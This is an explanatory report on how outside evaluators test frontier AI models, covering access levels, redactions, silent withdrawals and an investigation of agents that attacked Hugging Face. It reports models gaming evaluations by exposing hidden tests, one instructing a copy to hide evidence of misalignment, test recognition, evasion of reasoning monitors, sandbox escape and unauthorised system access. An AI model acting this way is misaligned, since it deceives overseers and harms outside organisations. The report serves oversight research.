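The answers were still OpenAI's own account of its model. Testing GPT-5 could show that an answer was implausible, but it could rarely confirm what OpenAI said about how staff had trained the model. A written assurance does make deception riskier, because an employee who signs off on a false answer has misled an outside body about a specific fact. The redactions removed part of this benefit, because an OpenAI engineer who knew that an answer was wrong could not have spotted the error in METR's report if the relevant wording was missing. Outsiders also could not compare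 the answers with facts that emerged later.

METR has since built on the method. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk that October, it followed up on the company's arguments in writing and in conversation, which gave it more chances to find a gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring for its *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the main claims from that questionnaire. Because the companies answered the same questions, METR can compare their answers and more easily notice an evasive one when the others are direct.

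### An informal understanding and a legal right

METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had required approval of the text of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving METR's conclusions about risk. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or led to any other changes it considered problematic. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

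The evaluation shows how much that right could cover. METR mainly measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if the affected attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

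METR nevertheless concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This outside opinion on a threshold determination was favorable to OpenAI. If the shared scores had supported the opposite conclusion, METR might have wanted to publish that instead, and OpenAI could have stopped it to the extent that the scores were not public. The informal understanding might well have held, but nobody has seen it tested by such a finding.

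A reader cannot infer the terms of one engagement from another, even between the same two organisations in the same year. Charnock and colleagues report that the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, including OpenAI, gave METR nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval. The companies took part in that exercise in February and March. OpenAI later required approval for METR's report on its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

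### The redaction summary statement

METR also puts a redaction summary statement at the head of a report, where it tells readers whether anything important to the report's conclusions has been removed without being described. Such omissions are dangerous because readers can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about. If METR instead notes that it left out two paragraphs about a training method, for example, readers know what kind of evidence is missing and can take that into account.

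For GPT-5, METR told readers that OpenAI's redactions had not altered METR's conclusions. In a clean redaction summary statement, METR also gives its judgement that readers are not missing something important without knowing it.

The device works because an NDA can oblige METR to stay silent about a fact, but a developer would find it much harder to make METR falsely declare that nothing important is missing. If a developer insists on removing a key test result and every mention of it, METR can no longer honestly give its usual assurance, so it has to reword the statement or leave it out. A reader who knows the usual wording can then tell that something is wrong, although METR has revealed nothing about the result. Some internet companies use the same idea, called a warrant canary. They regularly announce that they have received no secret government orders, and stop announcing it once they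 have.

This only works if METR includes the statement consistently and keeps its wording stable. If half of its reports had no statement, readers could learn nothing from its absence in another. A developer with the right to approve the whole text could also object to a reworded notice, since the rewording is a signal. METR would then have to choose between publishing a misleading report and publishing nothing, which would also leave readers without a signal.

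Even an honest, clean statement has limits, because METR decides what counts as important and readers who disagree cannot look at the missing material. METR also cannot vouch for evidence that the developer never showed it. Small omissions can also add up. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from the *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each place, so readers who know the report has gaps still can't tell whether a thinly supported passage was weak to begin with or lost its evidence in review.

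### What evaluators keep confidential themselves

Evaluators themselves choose to leave some information out of their reports. Apollo Research practises what it calls differential publishing, deciding how openly to share each piece of work based on its benefits and risks. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and staff have to justify lowering it. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from its publications.

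There are good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how an AI system deceived people might help someone build one that does it better. But Apollo's policy makes gaps in its reports harder to interpret, because readers may not know whether Apollo or the developer wanted something left out. Apollo's published norms commit it to communicating its findings truthfully and accurately, but not to disclosing who wanted an omission. They also don't specify whether a client may approve or block a report.

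METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The levels cover relationships with labs, policy work and funding as well as unreleased models. When a lab gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved in the evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, because outsiders could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

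METR's staff may not comment on AI companies using non-public information. They may say that a company's published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one lab's model more capable than another's. They should avoid blanket remarks outside official communication, such as saying that no lab has anything close to a certain capability.

These precautions make developers more willing to share sensitive material, and METR would probably see much less without them. They also leave few informal outlets for disagreement. A METR researcher who believes that a developer has misjudged an unreleased model is not supposed to hint at it in an interview or a social media post. The researcher has to raise the disagreement through an official METR publication, which is limited to what the contract allows. Because access is also restricted within METR, fewer colleagues have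 seen the raw evidence and can challenge METR's judgement that a redaction was unimportant.

### When results appear only in a system card

All of this applies only when the evaluator publishes something of its own. Often the public learns about outside testing from the developer's system card instead. The developer writes the card and chooses which results to include and what to say about them, so it doesn't need the power to redact or block anything.

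For some kinds of outside work, the developer normally reports the results itself. OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that would answer even harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model could help someone like themselves and how much it could help a novice. OpenAI included their scores in its assessment and described the exercise in the system card. After the outside review of its gpt-oss method, OpenAI published which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. That is more than most companies would volunteer, but the account of the assessors' criticism is still OpenAI's own.

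A summary of an evaluation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no evidence of a dangerous capability, but that it had only four days and the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. If the developer's system card includes only the finding, most readers will assume it came without caveats. The evaluator may need the developer's consent to publish those caveats. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts provides for cases in which OpenAI licenses the evaluator's own work back to the evaluator for research and publication, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work under some agreements.

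Readers are much better off when the developer and the evaluator each publish an account of the evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had a section on METR's evaluation, and METR published its own, longer report, so anyone could compare the two. The system card was better in at least one respect. When a reader asked which GPT-5 model METR had tested, Sato confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking and conceded that the system card had been clearer about this.

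## Who chooses the model version, the information and the time allowed?

Even an evaluator that is free to publish can report only what its access allowed it to find, and it can't test a model version it doesn't have. The developer usually sets the terms of that access, though the evaluator can negotiate them or turn down the work.

### A taxonomy of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: model access, information about the model, and time. (Charnock is also the first author of the separate paper on embedded assessments.)

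Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses, sometimes including the chain of thought. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data and get a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter the model's internal calculations and directly inspect the classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

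A developer may give an evaluator information about the model's training data, deployment and safeguards, or about the developer's own test results. The amount varies widely. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator with comprehensive information would read the full internal reports and transcripts and could judge whether they contradicted its findings.

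The paper combines these parts into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the raw chain of thought and versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
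| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 today, and would let companies mix levels to suit the model. AL3 was still experimental when the paper came out in January 2026, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. In some cases, evaluators had much less access than even AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

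The usual objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator that can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and a leaked record of a successful attack on the safeguards would help criminals. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that most of the risk is manageable because the evaluator can work through an interface without receiving the model itself, or on the developer's premises, with accounts that expire and logs of everything it opens. This seems right for AL2, since developers have already offered several of its elements to outsiders, but there is no comparable record for white-box access.

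### Testing the wrong version

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release. An evaluator that needs several weeks may have to start with an early checkpoint, and its results may not hold for the model the public gets. The early versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested were weaker than the released model. An early version can also look worse than the final one. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists a May 2025 assessment in which an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. If a developer responds to such a finding by saying it has fixed the problem, the evaluator can't check this without the later version.

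Apollo describes the checkpoints it tested in 2026 as "near-final" for GPT-5.4 and "representative" for GPT-5.5. These descriptions help the reader, but "representative" compares two versions of a model, and an evaluator with access to only one has to trust the developer about how similar they are.

A longer window can make this problem worse, because the model may change considerably in 20 business days. The evaluator could develop its tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final version. This would take only a few extra days, but they would come when the developer is most impatient to release.

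A developer can also change the model after the evaluator has finished. In August 2026 OpenAI published an update on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a new assessment of capabilities in all three areas that its safety framework tracks. METR evaluated Sol in June and lists no later report on it. If OpenAI altered Sol between June and August, METR's results are for a version that users no longer have.

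### Safeguards, hidden reasoning and usage limits

A model with its safeguards switched on may refuse a test it could have passed. Suppose a model can break into 14 of 20 test networks, but the evaluator receives the guarded version, which refuses 12 of the tasks and succeeds at 5 of the other 8. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, it will report a success rate of 25% instead of 70%. This matters for a threshold determination because people find ways around safeguards. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator needs an unguarded version to measure what the model can do, and the guarded one to judge how well the safeguards work.

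If the chain of thought is hidden, an evaluator who sees a wrong answer can hardly tell whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. Reading the reasoning can also change how the evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, and without the reasoning Apollo would have seen only that reassuring result. But in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, the reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

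OpenAI has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces since GPT-5, but these may be losing some of their value. OpenAI disclosed that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews this disclosure in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. That claim goes further than OpenAI's results, but an evaluator can no longer treat a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour as strong evidence that there was none.

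Usage limits also lower measured capability. Developers cap how many requests a user may send in a given time, and an evaluator working under an ordinary customer's limit may never collect enough runs for a reliable result. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, raising the token budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator with credits for only the smaller budget would have reported a much weaker model. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such scores as lower bounds.

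Evaluators also need to know how to set the model up. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its harness used "compaction", which preserves important context as the interaction grows. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness. This makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a model because they set it up badly, but it also makes their methods more dependent on the developer's advice.

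### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, poor measurement

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol avoided most of these problems. METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. OpenAI also gave METR its updated questionnaire answers and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved. In the taxonomy's terms, this was very good black-box access, with more background information than evaluators usually get. METR does not list fine-tuning or access to the model's internals among what it received.

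METR still couldn't measure the model's capability well, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's time horizon estimates for Sol were so far apart because when a model cheats on a long task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the task without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

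This difficulty has grown quickly. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. For GPT-5.4, removing the successes that came from cheating cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6, a big correction that still left a usable number. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update based on public models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

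OpenAI's access terms did not cause the cheating, but more time might have reduced its effect. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts influences how often a model cheats, so an evaluator with more time could close the loopholes, reword the instructions and run the tests again. As it was, METR's opinion that Sol was below the Critical threshold rested partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which made that opinion less independent.

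OpenAI told METR about incidents that tests alone would not have revealed, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. But METR saw only the incidents that OpenAI shared, and it could not determine through testing whether there were others. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is one of the main arguments for embedded evaluators.

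Apollo Research tested the same model, Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Earlier checkpoints can show whether a bad tendency grew or shrank during training. If it appears to have shrunk, the evaluator still has to work out whether the model improved or became better at hiding the tendency.

Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. If an earlier OpenAI model already posed a worrying risk, Sol could pose the same risk and get the same result. The comparison therefore helps show whether Sol was riskier than those models, but it couldn't establish that OpenAI had judged the absolute level of risk correctly.

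### Claude Opus 5.5: ten business days and five tasks

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026, through an interface over ten business days, half the time that even AL1 requires. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments.

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Both questions are close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also did not try to assess the model's alignment.

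Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports Anthropic's determination that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That sentence is compatible with METR's disclaimer, because a finding is consistent with a determination if it merely fails to contradict it. But a reader of the summary could easily think that outsiders had confirmed the determination. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is briefer still, naming METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as having tested the model before release.

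The table compares these evaluations with an earlier one, and with two exercises in which outsiders worked on a developer's internal systems.

| Engagement | What the evaluator could examine | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | A snapshot of the model | A week or less |
| METR, Anthropic's internal monitoring (March 2026) | Part of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's AI agents | Three weeks |
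| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Final checkpoint, unguarded version, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers, some incidents | Not given in METR's report |
| Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | The model and checkpoints from before its release | Not given in Apollo's list |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | The model, through an interface, on five tasks | Ten business days |
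| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's internal monitoring (October 2026) | The system that watches OpenAI's agents for misalignment | Three weeks |

In the two monitoring exercises, one METR employee found several novel vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found a number of them at OpenAI. They were looking for weaknesses in a system, and one confirmed example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The people who tested Opus 5.5 had to estimate how much a model could speed up a whole company's research, which is much harder for outsiders to do in two weeks.

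METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a "high-access" study. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. When an evaluator sees more of a developer's real work, the developer will have a plausible reason to remove more of the evaluator's evidence.

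### What a short window can miss

Suppose a model secretly sabotages one in every 1,000 long coding tasks, and the developer has determined that it doesn't sabotage its users' work. An evaluator has enough access to run 50 tasks a day. If the chance of sabotage in each run is p, then the chance that a run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the sabotage at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this gives:

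| Window | Runs | Chance of at least one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | 250 | 22% |
| 10 business days | 500 | 39% |
| 20 business days | 1,000 | 63% |
| 60 business days | 3,000 | 95% |

With a week of access, the evaluator will probably not see the model sabotage a task. Even with the 20 days in the European code, the evaluator would have a 37% chance of missing it. If customers then gave the released model a million such tasks a day, it would sabotage about 1,000 of them.

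A reader who thought, before the tests, that there was a 50% chance the model had this habit should still put the chance at about 44% after 250 clean runs, and at 27% after 1,000. A single confirmed case would refute the determination. Without one, an evaluator that suspected the determination was wrong would finish its week with nothing to publish against it, while the developer could quote "no evidence of sabotage" in its system card.

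The same arithmetic applies to dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack once in 1,000 attempts will probably look harmless after 250. But an attacker has no access window and can keep trying for as long as they can afford to. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short window by making the behaviour easier to provoke. If fine-tuning or a better harness raised the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the same 250 runs would have a 92% chance of revealing it. Charnock and colleagues similarly point out that word probabilities let an evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer runs. A developer that can't spare 20 days before a release could therefore offer grey-box access to make up for some of the lost time.

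The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, p is much lower during the evaluation than afterwards. It may even be zero, in which case extra runs won't help. This seems to be a practical concern, since Apollo found in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed.

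An evaluator can report a clean result more honestly by publishing the number of runs and the rate of sabotage it could have missed. By the usual 95% standard, 250 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1.2%, or roughly one task in 84. A developer promoting its model would find "we found no evidence of sabotage" far more useful than "we can't exclude sabotage in one task out of 100", although both describe the same tests. The evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research tested a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide any formal assessment of the model.

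## What happens if a developer withdraws before publication?

The public knows that Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, but when METR assessed several large developers together in early 2026, it let each one end the assessment without the public learning that it had begun. METR disclosed these terms in a footnote to the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It also made some frank admissions there about its own conduct.

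### How the pilot worked

The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR was assessing companies rather than particular models, so it did not have to fit the work around a release date.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also answered METR's questionnaire and described how quickly the technology was progressing. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with evidence from public models, system cards and other literature.

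METR then wrote a private report for each company. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR structure and negotiate the pilot, distinguishes these reports from the later industry-wide report. After the private reports, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

METR wrote the public report last and published it on May 19, at more than 300 pages. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned date and made minor edits based on their comments, to correct or add information. The companies could not block the report at this stage because their agreements gave them no right to approve it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, on the news aggregator backlist, reproduces METR's description of the terms, under which companies could approve non-public evidence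 but "had no editorial control".

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust.

### The silent exit

Until a company approved the first piece of non-public information for the public report, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not disclose its withdrawal. This option was valuable because the company could read METR's private report on its models and safeguards before deciding whether to leave. But it had to give up the option before METR wrote the public report, so it could not wait to see how that report portrayed it.

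If a company withdrew before publication, the report would lose that company's non-public evidence. METR could still discuss the company's released models and system cards, as it could for any developer. Readers would not learn of the gap from the redaction summary statement at the head of the report, because it covers only information from "participating companies". They would also be unlikely to hear of it through gossip, because only the researchers directly involved in work on a non-public model know which developer METR is working with, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

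METR says it allowed silent exits because it needs strong working relationships with the companies. No company has to let METR in, and this exercise had no established template. A developer that handed over information about unreleased models and the weaknesses of its monitoring could not know in advance what METR would find. If it disliked the process, it could withdraw silently and lose at most some staff time, rather than risk headlines about abandoning a safety assessment.

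METR has accepted worse terms elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. When an assessment covers only one company, a veto has almost the same effect as the company withdrawing silently. In the pilot, a company that left could withdraw its own evidence but could not stop METR from publishing a report on the others.

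### METR's admissions

A developer's right to withdraw can influence a report even if no developer uses it, because the evaluator knows that a dispute could lead a participant to leave. METR admitted that its working relationships affected the design of the pilot as well as smaller decisions. In particular, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies could still leave while they were negotiating over their first approvals, so METR was in a weak position just when it might have wanted to object.

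METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Cutting such claims is reasonable, but the report would be too favorable if METR kept equally weak praise, and readers can't check whether it did.

Third, METR admits that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may be a greater loss to the public than the missing claims. Suppose three companies had monitoring that was hard to fool and the fourth had monitoring that failed easily. A report could accurately state that monitoring quality varied across the industry, and the fourth company's customers would not learn that they had reason to worry. Each company also makes its own threshold determinations, so a report that distinguishes less between developers is less able to show that one of them has made a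 wrong determination.

A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This describes the pilot fairly, and METR wrote that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. Companies may need evaluators a little more now than they did then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and a company that has made this pledge needs a credible organisation to agree to assess it.

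### What METR got in return

METR defends these concessions by arguing that it saw far more than outside evaluators usually do. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR describes its access as "unprecedented". It says the depth of access and the breadth of its analysis let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed.

Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies. Information about the models' architecture showed that each company's most capable model could not reason through long chains of steps without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models to make this reasoning look legible. Both facts make the written reasoning more useful to a monitor, and METR could hardly have established either by testing the models from outside. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which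 their agents had misbehaved.

However, the evidence that METR presents as its most unusual, the three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, did not depend on the pilot's terms. An Anthropic employee had initiated that collaboration separately from the risk assessment. Acting in place of an AI model, the METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

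Nobody knows what the four companies would have agreed to without the option of a silent exit. One or two might have refused to take part, or all four might have publicly committed to stay. Still, allowing silent exits in return for participation seems reasonable for a first attempt, when companies had good reason to be nervous about an untried process. That reason is weaker now that they have seen how METR handles their information and what kind of report it writes. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn.

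### How silent exits distort the published record

A hypothetical example shows how much undisclosed withdrawals could matter. Suppose evaluators begin 100 assessments, 40 of which would be unfavourable to the developer. Developers withdraw from 75% of the unfavourable assessments before publication. They also withdraw from 5% of the rest, perhaps because they are short of staff.

| | Unfavourable | Favourable | Total | Share unfavourable |
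|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments begun | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Developer leaves | 30 | 3 | 33 | 91% |
| Published | 10 | 57 | 67 | 15% |

Suppose 40% of assessments are unfavourable, and 25% of those are published, compared with 95% of favourable ones. The chance that a published assessment is unfavourable is then (0.40 × 0.25) / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.67, or about 15%. A reader who sees only the published assessments would therefore think that bad results are much rarer than they are, even if every published report were completely accurate.

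The size of the distortion depends on how much more often developers withdraw from unfavourable assessments than from others. If they withdrew from a third of all assessments regardless of the result, 40% of the published ones would still be unfavourable. If they withdrew from 20% of the unfavourable assessments and 5% of the rest, the published share would be 36%, close to the true 40%.

If evaluators announced every exit, the chance that an exit concealed an unfavourable result would be (0.40 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.33, or about 91%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to want their exits kept quiet. Even the three that left favourable assessments have this reason, because outsiders would suspect them as much as the other 30.

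The 91% figure assumes that developers would withdraw just as often if withdrawals were public. They would probably withdraw less often, because a public withdrawal would protect them much less. If they withdrew from only 25% of the unfavourable assessments, about 34% of the published assessments would be unfavourable.

Other developers might refuse to start an evaluation. Suppose that 20 of the 40 developers facing an unfavourable result expected one and declined to take part, while everyone else stayed to the end. Evaluators would then publish 80 assessments, of which 20 (25%) would be unfavourable. The public would still get a more accurate picture than it did with silent exits. But the 20 developers that declined would never receive a private report, whereas a developer that leaves silently can read its report first and fix the problems. Silent exits might therefore make some companies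 safer while leaving the public worse informed.

A withdrawal also keeps information from other companies and outside scientists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. One reason she gives is that AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. If a developer withdraws after an evaluator finds a flaw in its monitoring, competitors with the same flaw may not discover it. Cotra also argues that published evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which they can't do if they don't know an assessment took place.

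### The four companies that stayed

The invented percentages are not estimates of how often developers withdraw, and no evidence has emerged that any company left METR's pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed after METR had prepared its private reports, and they let METR use some of their non-public information to support an unflattering conclusion. This is to their credit, but it would count for more if METR had compared them publicly, because the unflattering conclusion applied to all four companies.

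Readers still can't tell whether only four companies started. At the exit rates in the example, each company has a 67% chance of staying. If four had started, the chance that all would stay is 0.67⁴, or 20%. If five or six had started, the chance that exactly four would remain is about 33% in either case. Four names in the report are therefore compatible with no exits, one or two. This uncertainty is also unfair to the developers missing from the report, because readers can't distinguish a company that METR never approached from one that left.

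METR wanted these assessments to give a picture of the whole industry, and an undisclosed withdrawal would matter most for that picture. If a company with unusually poor safeguards had withdrawn, the report could be accurate about the remaining companies but too reassuring about the industry. METR's staff might word their conclusions more cautiously because of what they had seen, but they could not explain why.

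Withdrawals will become harder to hide if METR repeats the exercise with the same companies. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October 2026. The first four participants are now known, so readers would notice if one were missing from a later edition of the *Frontier Risk Report*, though they could not tell whether it had withdrawn or declined to join.

If the contract does not bar withdrawal, the simplest protection is to announce an assessment when it starts. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. If METR had not published it, journalists would have known to ask both organisations why.

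## How did the terms differ in two investigations of AI agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI acknowledged this on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies arranged for METR to investigate, but on very different terms.

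When an evaluator investigates an incident, the public already knows that something went wrong, so the developer can't hide the incident by withdrawing, but it can still limit what outsiders learn about the causes. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. The next day, it reached its agreement with OpenAI and accepted much less than it had proposed.

### What the investigators could examine at OpenAI

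Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the OpenAI investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It told them that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Checking for earlier administrator access was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, which may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. OpenAI had itself disclosed that its agents had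 been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its own infrastructure after July 13, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. These six closely resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

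The investigators found that a flawed test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was sensible to ask about the test, but the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training, so the investigators could not report whether OpenAI's training had also contributed. Readers could come away with a lopsided explanation even if every answer was accurate.

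The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR had also proposed asking whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement did not include either question.

At first, the investigators had two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and they returned on August 15 and 16.

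The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that tends to miss agents that stayed out of the attack. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates) from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

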